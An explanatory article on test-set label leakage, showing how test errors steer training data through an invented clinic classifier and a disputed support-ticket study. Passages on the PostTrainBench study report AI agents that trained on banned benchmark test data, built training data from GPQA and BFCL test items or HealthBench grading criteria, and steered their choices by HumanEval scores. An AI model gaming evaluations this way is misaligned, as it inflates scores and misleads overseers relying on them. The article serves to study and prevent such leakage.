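# Test-set label leakage through error-guided training data, and how to keep evaluation data sealed

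## Training, validation and test data, and what counts as leakage

A machine-learning model learns from labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the right answer (the label). Developers then score the model on a test set, a separate batch of labelled examples it has not learned from, to estimate how well it will do in use. Test-set label leakage happens when knowledge of the test set's answers influences how the model is built, which tends to make the estimate too high. This can happen without anyone copying a test example, and one common way is for a developer to study the model's test errors and then write new training data aimed at them.

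In an invented example, a developer at a clinic builds a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to mark patients' messages as urgent or routine. It gets 800 of 1,000 test messages right, or 80%. The developer reads the 200 mistakes and notices that many are urgent messages written in apologetic language, such as "sorry to bother you, but my chest has felt tight since breakfast". The developer then writes 300 new messages in the same style, labels them urgent, adds them to the training data and retrains the model. It scores 85% on the same 1,000 test messages.

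All 300 training messages are new, and the classifier may well be better, since patients do understate things and it used to miss them. But the 85% score no longer fairly measures the improvement, because the developer decided what to train on by looking at which test messages the classifier had got wrong, then tested it on the same messages again.

### What each data set is for

Developers usually split labelled data into training, validation and test sets. The learning algorithm uses the training set to fit the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions. Developers keep the validation set out of the fitting and use it repeatedly to decide which version to keep, how long to train and what sort of data to collect next. The sealed test set influences no decisions, and developers score the model on it once, at the end. *Training validation and test samples*, a page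 of Statlect's online statistics textbook, lists 60-20-20, 70-15-15 and 80-10-10 as popular percentage splits, but gives priority to making both held-out sets large enough for reliable estimates.

Validation and test data should be separate because a score used to choose a model tends to overstate how well that model will do on new data. A developer who tries thirty versions and keeps the one with the best validation result has chosen it partly for its quality and partly for its luck on those particular examples, and the luck will not carry over to new ones. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) therefore counts any data used to pick settings or decide when to stop training as development data, and reserves the word "test" for data with no role in development. By that standard, the clinic's 1,000 messages were a test set for the first score and a validation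 set for the second, regardless of the file's name.

Some statisticians prefer to fit models on all the data, with no test set. *Spending our Data*, the chapter on data splitting in the textbook *Tidy Modeling with R*, acknowledges that this view has merit but recommends keeping an unbiased set of observations as "the final arbiter of model quality" unless the data are "pathologically small".

### What a score on untouched data estimates

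The classifier's true accuracy, p, is the share of all possible messages from the same source that it would classify correctly. A developer can't observe p directly, but can estimate it by drawing n of these messages at random and recording a 1 for each correct prediction and a 0 for each wrong one. Each result has probability p of being a 1, so its expected value is p. The test score is the average of the n results, so its expected value is also p, which makes it an unbiased estimate. The score from any single test set may be too high or too low, but over many possible test sets the errors in the score average out to zero.

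The size of a typical miss follows from the same setup. A single 0-or-1 result has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the square root of that is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 80% accuracy on 1,000 examples, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors either way, from 77.5% to 82.5%.

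Halving the standard error of an accuracy estimate takes four times as many examples. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook, works out the worst case, where the true accuracy is near 50%. It takes about 2,500 examples to bring the standard error down to one percentage point, which is larger than many reported improvements, and 10,000 to bring two standard errors down to one point. These figures rest on a large-sample approximation. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds at any sample size, gives roughly 15,000 instead of 10,000.

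The formula assumes that the n results are independent, but rows in a file may not be. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 short brain-wave recordings from 30 people. For a claim about how a model will do on new people, that is a sample of 30. If the clinic's 1,000 messages came from 120 patients, each with their own way of writing, the uncertainty about the model's performance on new patients is probably larger than 1.3 points.

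The formula also assumes that nobody has fitted the classifier to the test messages. Dive into Deep Learning describes this as choosing the classifier "absent any contact with the test set". The clinic's developer did so for the classifier that scored 80%, but then used its mistakes on the test messages to write training data for the one that scored 85%. A different 1,000 test messages would have led to different mistakes, a different 300 training messages and a different retrained classifier. For the retrained classifier, the test messages are therefore no longer a random sample of messages. Because its training data were written to suit them, it is likely to do better on them than on new messages, in which case its expected score is higher than p.

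The standard error does not reflect this problem. For a score of 85%, it is 1.1 points, slightly smaller than before. It measures the scatter that comes from drawing a finite sample and has no term for bias. Bias is the average value of inflation, which is the measured score minus the score the same model would get on unlimited fresh data. On an untouched test set, inflation averages zero. At the clinic it probably averages more than zero, but we can't tell from the 85% alone whether it accounts for a small part of the five-point gain or most of it.

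### Leakage and label leakage

The standard definition of leakage comes from *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2012), which was written after disputes over leaks in several public data-mining competitions. It defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target, the thing to be predicted, that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". The word "legitimately" matters because a label in the training set is also information about the target, and learning from it is acceptable.

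This definition is broad enough to include a model that predicts yearly salary from a monthly salary column. That fault is in the inputs and would exist even if nobody had opened the test set. According to *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026), Kaufman and colleagues divide leakage by whether the features (the input columns) or the training examples are illegitimate.

For judging a test score, it is more useful to define leakage more narrowly, as any flow of information from evaluation data into the building of the model being evaluated. Label leakage is the flow of information that depends on the test labels, including the fact that a prediction was wrong. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (Lones, 2021) gives an example of leakage in which variables are rescaled by their means and ranges over the whole data set, which uses information from the test examples but not necessarily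 their labels.

The clinic's 300 messages are label leakage. In the division by features and examples, they count as illegitimate training examples, though unusual ones, because each is realistic, correctly labelled and written from scratch by the developer. They are illegitimate only because of how the developer came to write them, and only in relation to those 1,000 test messages. If the developer scored the same classifier on a test set newly collected from the same patients' inbox, the 300 messages would be ordinary training data.

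If a nurse had instead told the developer, before anyone opened the test set, that frightened patients tend to apologise, the developer might have written the same 300 messages, and there would have been no leakage. This kind of leakage is hard to police because the information passes from the test set to the training data through a person's memory. DSSG's *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage* (2020), a practitioners' list from the Data Science for Social Good fellowship, calls the use of human domain knowledge a "gray area" because developers want to use everything they know, but some of that knowledge can make a model look better than it will be in use.

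### Copying, steering and selecting

People use "test-set leakage" for at least three different things, and it is worth keeping them apart because they call for different checks.

- **Copying.** Test examples, or near-duplicates of them, end up in the training set, and the model can memorise their answers. *LeakageDetector* calls this overlap leakage.
- **Steering.** Test labels influence which examples go into the training set, as at the clinic. No test example need be among them.
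- **Selecting.** Developers use test scores to choose between models, for instance by training twenty and reporting the best result. The training examples can stay exactly as they were.

The first of those names comes from *LeakageDetector* (2025), which describes a plugin that scans machine-learning code for leaks. It also uses the term "multi-test leakage" for scoring several times on the same test data, which is how selection is usually done. Roth similarly distinguishes memorization, where a model trains on copies of evaluation rows, from selection, where the best of several results leads partly because of noise. Steering has no such settled name, and Roth's twenty-nine experiments on leakage don't cover it, because none has a developer write new examples in response to test errors.

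Steering deserves separate treatment because the checks for the other two miss it. A search for duplicates between the clinic's training and test sets would find nothing. A scan of the code might flag the second scoring on the same test data, but it wouldn't show why the 300 messages exist. Steering also changes what the model learns, whereas selecting among finished models leaves the models themselves unchanged.

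Error-guided data creation means collecting, labelling or writing training examples that target errors a model has made. It is a sensible way to improve a model, and the validation set is there to supply the errors. It becomes label leakage when the errors come from the data later used to compute the reported score.

Real projects mix these cases. A developer who writes three batches of messages and keeps the one with the best test score has both steered and selected. *Using AntiPatterns to avoid MLOps Mistakes* (2021), a catalogue of bad habits in machine-learning projects, covers both under the name "Grade-your-own-Exam". Developers with access to the final test set test against it repeatedly and modify the model until it does better. The catalogue calls the result "implicit data leakage".

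### What "this prediction was wrong" reveals

In a two-class task, deleting the label column does not protect the test labels if the developer still receives a list of the examples the model got wrong. The developer can work out the exact label of each listed example by reversing the model's prediction. If the classifier marked a message as routine and the prediction was wrong, the message must be urgent.

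With ten categories, marking a prediction "wrong" rules out only one of them, but anyone who can read the message will often be able to tell which of the other nine is correct. A list of errors also reveals the label of every example not on it, because the model's predictions for those examples were correct. This is true however many categories there are. For a ten-category model with 80% accuracy on 1,000 examples, the list reveals 800 labels exactly and narrows down the other 200.

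A single total score reveals much less than a list of errors. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that the error rate on n examples can take only n + 1 values. With 1,000 examples, that is 1,001 possibilities, or just under ten bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). In a two-class task, the list of errors gives the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions.

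Even ten bits is some information, and it adds up. An exercise in Dive into Deep Learning asks how many models someone must submit to learn every test label if they have the test inputs but see only each model's error rate. In a two-class task, about one model per example is enough. They can submit any set of predictions, then change one prediction at a time and see whether the error rate rises or falls. Few developers would do this on purpose, but it shows that every score someone reads carries some information about the labels.

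### The vault

In a textbook passage that Hardt and Recht quote, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman write that the test set should ideally stay in a "vault" and come out only at the end of the data analysis. If developers instead use it repeatedly and keep the model with the smallest test error, that error will understate the true one, "sometimes substantially". Duda and Hart, whom Hardt and Recht also quote, gave a similar warning in 1973. They distinguished the familiar mistake of "testing on the training data" from a less obvious one, "training on the testing data", in which a classifier goes through a long series of refinements guided by repeated tests on the same data. They remarked that the second mistake often escapes attention until someone obtains new test samples.

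Lones tells researchers to apply the rule by setting the test data aside at the start of the project and using them once, at the end, to measure a single model. He also advises against looking closely at the test data during the first exploration of the data, before any model exists to make errors, because what researchers notice can unconsciously shape their assumptions.

Few benchmark researchers follow the rule of keeping test data in a vault. Hardt and Recht call it safe advice that "couldn't be further from the reality of modern practice", since popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations. Hardt writes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that practitioners did the opposite of what statistics prescribed, and that benchmarks have nonetheless "in some sense, worked". This is evidence against treating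 the rule as absolute, but it is weaker reassurance for the clinic. Public benchmarks typically have one fixed split into training and test data, so most of that reuse probably involved choosing and adjusting models, with little writing of new training examples to suit the test errors.

Dive into Deep Learning takes a middle position. It recommends consulting test sets as rarely as possible, and being stricter when the stakes are high and the data set is small. A clinic sorting urgent messages with 1,000 test examples meets both conditions. The chapter also suggests that people who run a series of benchmarks keep several test sets and, after each round, use the old one as a validation set. The clinic's developer could also use the 1,000 messages for validation, but would then need newly labelled messages to test the retrained classifier before reporting its score.

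## How test labels reach the training data

The clinic's developer read 200 test errors, noticed a pattern and wrote 300 new messages to match it. Test labels can also reach the training data by more or less direct routes. Six routes apply to any classifier, and three more apply to language models.

In one example, a patient wrote, "Sorry to bother you, but my chest has felt tight since breakfast." The message is labeled urgent in the test set, but the classifier marked it routine.

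The routes below are ordered roughly from most to least direct, not by how much harm they do. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compared five kinds of leak in small tabular datasets. Two of them used test labels only to choose input columns or compute averages, yet inflated scores about as much as copying test rows into the training set.

### Test examples in the training set

In the simplest case, the chest message goes into the training set unchanged, labelled urgent. A near-copy, such as "Apologies for troubling you, but my chest has been tight since I had breakfast," has much the same effect. The question and its answer both enter the training data, and the model can learn them together.

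Developers know not to train on test data, but a misleading file can lead them to do it by accident. *ABot-ER* (2026) describes a model that answers questions and plans actions for robots. Its developers found that an old pool of planning data contained official test trajectories (recorded sequences of actions) from EB-ALFRED, one of their benchmarks. They checked the data because the model had scored 100 on that benchmark without improving on two related ones. The 100 came from an unrelated bug, not the leak. A script had summarised the results when only 12 of 300 test episodes had finished. Over all 300, the contaminated model scored an unremarkable 27.

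*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes another misleading file. The study gave AI agents ten hours and one graphics processor to raise a small language model's score on a chosen benchmark, and banned training on test data. One benchmark, BFCL, tests whether a model can call software functions correctly. Its public download has a subset named "train" that actually holds the evaluation data, and one agent repeatedly trained on it. Other agents used test data without being misled in this way. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, and repeated them ten times, with a comment in its code about overfitting to GPQA.

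When developers create synthetic examples before splitting the data, small classifiers can end up training on near-copies of test examples. Somón Sánchez and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Class-Dependent Hybrid Data Augmentation for Multiclass Migraine Classification under Severe Class Imbalance*, found this problem in an earlier study that used SMOTE, a method that makes new examples by interpolating between real ones. If a synthetic patient lies halfway between two real patients, a random split can put the synthetic patient in the training set and one of the real ones in the test set, even though no row was copied and the splitting code looks standard.

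Filters catch exact copies much better than rewordings. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training language models, takes about twenty phrases of eight words each from every benchmark item and drops any training sample that contains at least half of an item's phrases. The reworded chest message shares at most five consecutive words with the original, so it would pass. *Rufus-Air* acknowledges that such filters "cannot rule out all leakage".

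In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They then ran published filters over these duplicates, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. The search also found word-for-word copies of about half of one benchmark, ZebraLogic, and the Olmo team has since addressed the problem.

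### Misclassified test examples as seeds

Suppose the developer keeps the chest message out of the training set but pastes it into a language model and asks for ten more urgent messages like it. One of them reads, "I hate to make a fuss, but there's a heavy feeling across my chest that came on after lunch." The developer adds all ten to the training data.

The developer used the chest message as a seed example and asked for urgent messages, so the generated training messages share its label and most of its subject and tone. The developer can still truthfully say that no test message went into training. A duplicate search might catch the closest imitations, but if nobody saved the prompt, nobody can tell from the training file what the language model was imitating.

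Training items generated from a seed can be hard to distinguish from near-copies of it. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, and the example of the heavy feeling after lunch arguably qualifies. They also trained models on duplicates of half a benchmark's items and found that scores on the other half often rose too. Training on items generated from the clinic's 200 errors might therefore raise its score even on test messages that nobody used as seeds.

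AI agents have also worked from individual test failures. In *PostTrainBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 went through the BFCL failures of the model it was training by sample number and generated training data to address them. Rank and colleagues classed this as contamination, alongside outright copying. That is fair here because the failures came from the same benchmark used for the final score.

### Test errors pick the region, training examples supply the seeds

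A more careful developer uses the test errors only to decide where to look for seed messages. They plot the messages by similarity and see that many errors fall among short, apologetic ones. They then choose a seed from the training messages in that group: "Sorry to be a nuisance, but my lips have swollen up since I took the new tablets." The language model uses it to write a new message: "I feel silly asking, but my tongue has gone puffy and it's getting worse." The new message no longer mentions the chest and keeps only the test message's apologetic manner and label.

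Here the test labels affect the training data through the choice of region. Choosing one region out of sixteen conveys at most four bits, far less than a full list of errors. But the errors in this test set are concentrated in that region partly by chance, so the new data go there instead of to an equally weak region where the test messages happened to be easy.

Test labels can influence the training data when developers use test errors to choose where to add data. This is easy to miss when the developers follow the sensible rule of taking seeds only from training data. *iGAiVA* (Jin, Carrasco-Revilla and Chen, 2024) describes a support-ticket classifier whose developers stated that rule while using test errors in this way.

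*ABot-ER* uses a more guarded version. A language-model agent reads the model's errors on individual benchmark items and proposes what data to add, but it doesn't get those items as source material. When errors on one video benchmark clustered around the order of events and recovery from failure, the remedy was a set of training-only video questions from five separate domains. The developers also check that related benchmarks agree before accepting that a weakness is real. This should screen out some quirks of a single test, but it isn't possible where only one benchmark covers an ability. Benchmark errors also still determine what the model trains on.

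### Error patterns that travel by memory

Weeks after closing the error list, the developer emails the nurses who supply training messages and asks for more from patients who play down serious symptoms. A nurse finds one that says, "Probably nothing, but Dad's speech has gone slurred this evening and he keeps dropping his fork."

This message is real, and the nurse who labelled it urgent has never seen the test set. It contains no apology and doesn't mention chest pain. Its only connection to the test message is one line in an email and the memory that prompted it. A labelling rule based on the same memory can affect much more of the training data. If the developer tells annotators that any new physical symptom counts as urgent whatever the tone, hundreds of existing training labels may change at once. Instructions in a prompt for a language model that writes or labels examples can have the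 same effect.

The developer may not notice doing any of this, and the finished data won't reveal it.

AI agents tend to leave a written record of what they did. Rank and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5 had opened the evaluation files of HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, extracted the mix of themes and the grading criteria, and written training data to match. *ABot-ER* has a milder case in its archive. In one failed attempt at a task, six actions succeeded, but the plan left out the step of putting the object in place. The developers turned this into a general requirement that training plans run to a verified end. Leakage is harder to recognize when the lesson is as sensible as this one, which the developers could probably have learned from validation failures.

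### Labels corrected only where the model was wrong

Test labels can influence the training data even when the developer only corrects existing labels and adds no new messages. Suppose many of the test errors are on messages about medication, so the developer rechecks the training labels on medication messages and fixes the wrong ones. Every correction is justified, but wrong labels on other topics remain because the test results gave the developer no reason to check them.

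*ABot-ER* reports a case close to this. When asked to mark a target area in an image, the model returned eight correctly formatted points, all outside the area. The developers found that their training labels had mixed up target areas with the end points of movements and the paths of hands, and they rebuilt the labels. The fault was real and worth fixing, but the developers checked those labels because of a benchmark error.

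A related habit is to correct test labels only where they differ from the model's predictions. Suppose 40 of the clinic's 1,000 test labels are mistaken. Thirty are among the 200 apparent errors, where the classifier was right and the label was wrong. The other ten are among the 800 apparent successes, where both were wrong. Correcting all 40 labels would give 800 + 30 − 10 = 820 correct predictions, or 82%. Correcting only the 30 among the apparent errors gives 830, or 83%. The score comes out too high even though information flows from the model's predictions into the test labels, the reverse of leakage.

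### Keeping the data set with the best test score

Test labels can also influence the training data when the developer reads no errors. The developer could ask a language model for five different batches of 300 messages, train a classifier on each, and keep the batch whose classifier scores best on the test set. This uses only five test scores, and a choice among five conveys at most 2.3 bits. Still, the best batch is chosen partly because its classifier happened to do well on those 1,000 test messages. Teams may overlook this because they think they are only improving the data, when they are also choosing between models.

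Rank and colleagues print a condensed log of an agent doing something similar. The agent, Claude Opus 4.5, trained a model on up to 20,000 examples and tested it on 150 problems from HumanEval, a programming benchmark, where the model scored 28.7%. The agent then trained on up to 30,000 examples, with two passes over the data instead of one, and submitted the resulting model, which scored 37.3%. Much of the gain may well be real, since the second model had more training, but the agent was guiding its decisions with scores from the same benchmark that would be used to grade it.

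*ABot-ER* chooses between saved versions of its model partly by counting the benchmarks on which each version beats a fixed set of public models. It then reports results on those same benchmarks, so the selection rule favours versions with more wins, which readers are likely to notice.

Agents can now run this loop without a person. *RSI-Prime* (2026) surveys research in which agents prepare data, train models and iterate on evaluation feedback. It also mentions agents that ran training repeatedly but rarely changed their initial strategy in response to feedback, which would limit how much label information leaks through their choices. An agent that used feedback better would leak more if the feedback came from the test set.

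### Test items sent to an outside provider

The developer might paste all 200 misclassified messages, with their correct labels, into a commercial chatbot and ask what they have in common. The reply may lead to a new collection request, this time based on a pattern found by the chatbot rather than the developer. The provider also now holds 200 labelled test messages. If it trains a later model on them, that model's training data will include part of the clinic's test set.

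*Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) called this "indirect data leaking". Providers may struggle to find test items among user inputs because people shorten or alter the items, or surround them with instructions. Those instructions also explain the task, which makes the material more useful for training. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) reports an estimate that researchers had sent about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

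That figure measures exposure and doesn't show that OpenAI trained on any of the samples. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) argues that companies have a strong incentive to audit user inputs and retrain where their models do badly. *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (2024) cites OpenAI documentation saying that the company used conversations from its web interface for this purpose, but not requests sent through its API. The risk therefore depends on the provider, the channel and the terms in force at the time, and outsiders mostly have to rely on the provider's own account of how it uses the data.

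The exposure matters to the clinic only if the clinic later uses one of that provider's newer models to sort messages or write training data. It does not affect a small classifier that the clinic trains on its own messages.

### Teacher models that have seen the test data

Developers often train a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher", which is called distillation. If the teacher has trained on the test set, some of what it learned can reach the student through material unrelated to the test. *Data Laundering* (2024) demonstrated this with a deliberately contaminated teacher and a legitimate training set.

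In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained student models on material much less related to the test. They first trained teacher models on GPQA questions, including ones they later used for testing. The teachers then wrote answers to general instructions from the Dolly data set, and the students trained on those answers. The average GPQA score of four students rose from 26.25% to 31.06%. When the students trained only on number sequences the teachers generated, the average still rose, to 29.42%.

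The result for general instructions is more convincing than the one for number sequences. For the smallest student, the researchers repeated the experiment with a clean teacher that had not trained on GPQA. With general instructions, the contaminated teacher produced a gain of 5.05 points and the clean teacher produced none. With number sequences, the contaminated teacher produced a gain of 3.54 points, but the clean teacher produced 2.02. The difference of 1.52 points is three questions out of 198, and a single score on this test has a standard error of about three points.

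Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on the training questions of another benchmark, ARC-Challenge, and some students improved on its test questions. That isn't leakage, because the teachers were trained only on questions meant for training. Whether a student's gain is legitimate depends on what its teacher was trained on, which the student's developer often can't inspect. Comparing the student's training data with the test set won't help, because the two may not overlap even if the teacher was trained on test questions.

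Anyone who uses a language model to write training examples faces a weaker version of this problem. The model may well have been trained on a public benchmark. It probably hasn't seen a clinic's private test messages, unless someone has pasted them into a chatbot.

### Training tasks modelled on a benchmark

Language-model developers also commission training tasks that resemble a benchmark. Many of these tasks are for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

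In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel remarked that models seemed smarter than their economic impact would imply. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, offered two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning might make models too single-minded, and people choosing training tasks might inadvertently "take inspiration from the evals" because they want the model to do well on release. The second, combined with models' poor ability to generalise, could explain much of the gap between test scores and usefulness, he said. Patel added that the "real reward hacking" might be by human researchers too focused on evaluations.

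Sutskever was offering a hypothesis, and he described what companies do partly from hearsay. The market for training tasks gives the hypothesis some support. For a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered input from 18 people who build or use such tasks. They describe coding tasks similar to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, and bounties for training environments based on prominent benchmarks. One interviewee thought the best task writers were probably people who had created widely used benchmarks. But Barber and Denain also report fast-growing demand for office work such as filing expense reports, so benchmarks are not the only model for new tasks.

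Sellers of training data can have a direct interest in test scores. Surge AI's catalogue, *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf*, advertises "Published gains on public benchmarks" and coding tasks compatible with SWE-bench. Some customers can train on a data set first and pay only if it "moves the metrics that matter". If a customer's metric is a public benchmark, the customer is choosing training data by its effect on the test score.

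Test labels influence the training data when a developer uses them to identify the items its model failed, then commissions tasks to match those items. A contractor who writes tasks in the same format from the benchmark's public description uses no test labels. The finished tasks could look identical in both cases.

Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on reworded items from a benchmark could raise scores on its other items while doing little for related benchmarks. A model drilled on one kind of task may therefore do just as well on new questions of that kind, so fresh test data would not expose how narrow the improvement is. The model's score would not be statistically inflated, but it would still mislead anyone who took it as a sign of broader ability.

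### Three questions for any workflow

Sharma recommends asking what held-out information can influence a model, and how directly. For error-guided data, three narrower questions do most of the work:

1. Whose errors did someone, or some program, read?
2. Where did the seed examples come from?
3. Which data measured the gain?

| Workflow | Errors read | Seeds | Gain measured on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
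| A language model imitates the chest message | Test | Test | Same test set | Leakage through the seed and the choice of target |
| A language model imitates the swollen-lips message | Test | Training | Same test set | Leakage through the choice of target |
| *ABot-ER* requests new planning data | Benchmarks | Sources other than benchmark items | Same benchmarks | Leakage through the choice of target |
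| The developer works from validation errors | Validation | Training or validation | Sealed test set | No leakage by these routes |
| The developer imitates the chest message, then collects new test messages | Old test set | Old test set | Fresh test set | A fair score, with the old test set now serving as validation data |

A good answer to the third question can make up for bad answers to the first two. For example, the clinic could replace its original 300 test messages with newly collected ones. If a language model wrote some of the training data, the new messages must also be ones that model has never seen.

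## A disputed case: new training data for a support-ticket classifier

The developers of iGAiVA, the support-ticket system, used test errors to decide where to look for seeds, but said they took the seeds themselves from training data. Reviewers objected. In March 2025, Jin and colleagues posted a revised version of their paper, with appendices containing two rounds of reviews from PacificVis, a visualization conference that had rejected the paper, and their replies to the reviewers. The paper's tables are detailed enough for readers to check many of the claims.

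### From red dots to new training messages

Inetum, an IT services company, builds classifiers that route help-desk messages to the right specialists. For one system, its team in Spain had 39,100 labelled messages in 15 classes, numbered T1 to T15. The classes ranged in size from 11,350 messages about account activation and access to 180 about humanitarian aid for Ukraine (T13).

The team trained a CatBoost classifier, which combines many small decision trees, on 31,280 messages and tested it on the other 7,820. The team had spent months adjusting the training settings, and the best version classified 82.1% of the test messages correctly. Recall, the share of a class's messages that the classifier assigns to that class, ranged from 97.6% for general IT support to 17.8% for T13.

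Recall tended to be lower in small classes, so Jin and colleagues turned from the settings to the training data. Their workflow goes like this:

1. The software represents each message by 28,927 numbers based on its words, then condenses these into 20 dimensions that capture the main differences between messages.
2. The developer picks a class with low recall and plots its messages on two dimensions at a time. Training messages are yellow-green. Test messages are blue if the classifier got them right and red if it got them wrong.
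3. A heat map estimates the error rate across the plot, and the developer draws a line between the more and less accurate regions.
4. The developer takes training messages from the less accurate region as seeds. A language model based on GPT-3.5 writes five new messages for each seed.
5. The team adds the new messages to the training set, retrains the classifier and scores it on the same 7,820 test messages.

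On average, the developers looked at ten or more plots before generating a set of messages. For T13, they saw more red on the left of one plot, chose seeds from the training messages there, and used them to generate 525 new messages. T13's recall rose from 18% to 31%.

At five messages per seed, 525 messages require 105 seeds. T13 had only 135 training messages, so the "region" contained more than three quarters of them. The plots barely narrowed the choice of seeds for the class that the paper uses as its main example. They narrowed it more for T11, which covers errors in RPG programming, where the developers used only 22 of 377 training messages.

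They then added new synthetic sets to the earlier ones for a second and third round. They report 22 guided runs in total, all scored on the same test messages.

### Six more correct answers out of 45

The test set had 45 messages from T13. The original classifier got 8 right and the retrained one got 14, so the rise from 18% to 31% is a difference of six messages. A range of two standard errors either side of each score runs roughly from 6% to 29% before retraining and from 17% to 45% after.

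Both classifiers were tested on the same messages, so counting the answers that changed is more informative. If the retrained classifier corrected six answers and introduced no new errors, two equally good classifiers would produce a result at least that lopsided about once in 32 tries. If it corrected eight and introduced two errors, that figure is about once in nine. Jin and colleagues report only the net change, so we can't tell which case is closer to what happened. Both calculations assume that nobody used the test messages to choose the class or write the new data.

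The developers' other runs raise more doubt about T13. A set of 110 messages aimed at T11 raised T13 from 8 correct to 15, while the 525 messages written for T13 itself raised it to 14. It is hard to see why messages about programming errors would teach a classifier to recognise requests about aid for Ukraine. A second set of 525 messages aimed at T13 raised it only to 9. When the developers combined data for T11 and T13, T13 scored 12 in one run and 10 in another, lower than with either of the first two sets alone.

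The table below converts the published changes in recall into numbers of test messages. It covers the ten guided runs of the first round and ten runs with randomly chosen seeds, one of which targeted T11 and T12 together.

| Class | Correct at first | Guided sets for this class | Random sets for this class | Sets for other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T11, RPG programming errors | 87 of 94 | +2, +2 | +3, +1 | 0 to +2 |
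| T12, email security and attachments | 24 of 64 | +2, +8 | −1, −2 | −5 to +1 |
| T13, aid for Ukraine | 8 of 45 | +6, +1 | +3 | −1 to +7 |
| T14, office internet connections | 71 of 135 | +20, +15 | +4, −2 | −6 to +2 |
| T15, integration with Infojobs | 44 of 117 | +11, +10 | +4 | −11 to −2 |

The last column shows roughly how much each class's score changes when the developers retrain with data meant for something else. Fourteen of the seventeen such sets raised T13's score, and the average gain was almost three messages. The two guided sets written for T13 raised it by an average of 3.5 messages. Most of the gain in the paper's main example could therefore have come from retraining with almost any extra data.

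One likely reason is regression to the mean. T13 attracted attention because it had the lowest recall of the 15 classes, and the lowest of 15 noisy scores is probably low partly by chance. Its next score will tend to be higher even if the classifier hasn't improved.

A follow-up study, *AutoGeTS* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2025), fits this explanation. It automated the choice of seeds for the same 39,100 messages. Its classifier had a recall of 33.3% on T13 before training on any synthetic data. The results imply the same number of test messages in each class as in the iGAiVA study, so both studies probably used the same 7,820 test messages. If so, the starting classifier in *AutoGeTS* got 15 of the 45 T13 messages right, more than the iGAiVA classifier did after training on 525 messages written for that class. The *AutoGeTS* classifier also started with higher overall accuracy (85.6% against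 82.1%), apparently because of different training settings.

T14 and T15 provide much better evidence for synthetic data. The guided sets added 20 and 15 correct answers in T14, while sets aimed at other classes changed the number correct by between −6 and +2. The contrast is just as clear in T15. Retraining noise can't plausibly explain these gains, so the synthetic messages almost certainly made the classifier better at those test messages. The gains don't establish whether it also got better at messages outside the test set.

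Gains in single classes did little for the overall score. The largest rise in overall recall across the 22 guided runs was 0.9 percentage points, or about 70 messages out of 7,820, which two runs reached. The overall score rose in ten runs, fell in seven and was unchanged to three decimal places in five. The average change was less than a tenth of a point. The largest gain among 22 runs is also likely to be partly luck. Even in the run where T13 gained six messages and the overall score rose by 0.9 points, recall fell in seven other classes.

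### Guided seeds against random seeds

The runs with random seeds were meant to show that the plots were worth using. Jin (2025) reports the same experiments in his doctoral thesis, *Improving Machine Learning Models Through Enrichment of Training Data*. He counts an improvement in the target class in all ten first-round guided runs and in seven of the ten random ones. He argues that this comparison makes random fluctuation an unlikely explanation for the gains.

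For T14 and T15, he is probably right about random fluctuation. But the comparison doesn't show that the plots caused the difference, because the guided sets were usually much larger. Each guided set had 525 messages for T13 and 1,485 for T15, against 250 random messages for each class. T11 was the only class with a random set larger than the guided ones (250 messages against 110), and there the random set did better by one test message. Three random sets also targeted classes that no guided set did.

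Making the sets the same size would have fixed that problem but not the leakage. Only the guided seeds came from regions where the classifier mislabeled these particular test messages, and those regions may partly reflect chance. Nobody disputed that targeting test errors raises the test score, which is what a comparison with random seeds can show.

### What the reviewers objected to

In the first round of reviews, in November 2024, one reviewer called the evaluation invalid. The reviewer wrote that the system highlights misclassified test messages and encourages developers to reduce those errors, so it is no surprise that they can. The hard question is whether the classifier also improves on unseen messages. In the worst case, the changes could make it less accurate on them.

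The reviewer's remedy was a three-way split into training, validation and test messages, with developers reading errors only in the validation set.

Jin and colleagues resubmitted the paper without this change. In December the same reviewer repeated the objection, quoted the passage about keeping test data in a "vault", and said that a valid experiment would take little more effort than the invalid one. A second reviewer called the use of the red dots a "label leak". A third said the test set was serving as a validation set, and suggested either using a three-way split or adding evidence from later use of the classifier on unseen data. The fourth agreed that the system could overfit the test data.

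The reviewers had other complaints, including unclear passages and the lack of a comparison with fully automatic data generation. But Jin and colleagues believed the charge of leakage was the critical reason for the rejection, and they answered it at length.

The authors and the reviewer seem to have misunderstood each other over the word "generalize". In their report on the revisions, the authors called a request about generalizability "an ambitious long-term endeavor" and discussed other data sets. The reviewer took this as an answer to the request for a three-way split, which only required holding back other messages from the same system.

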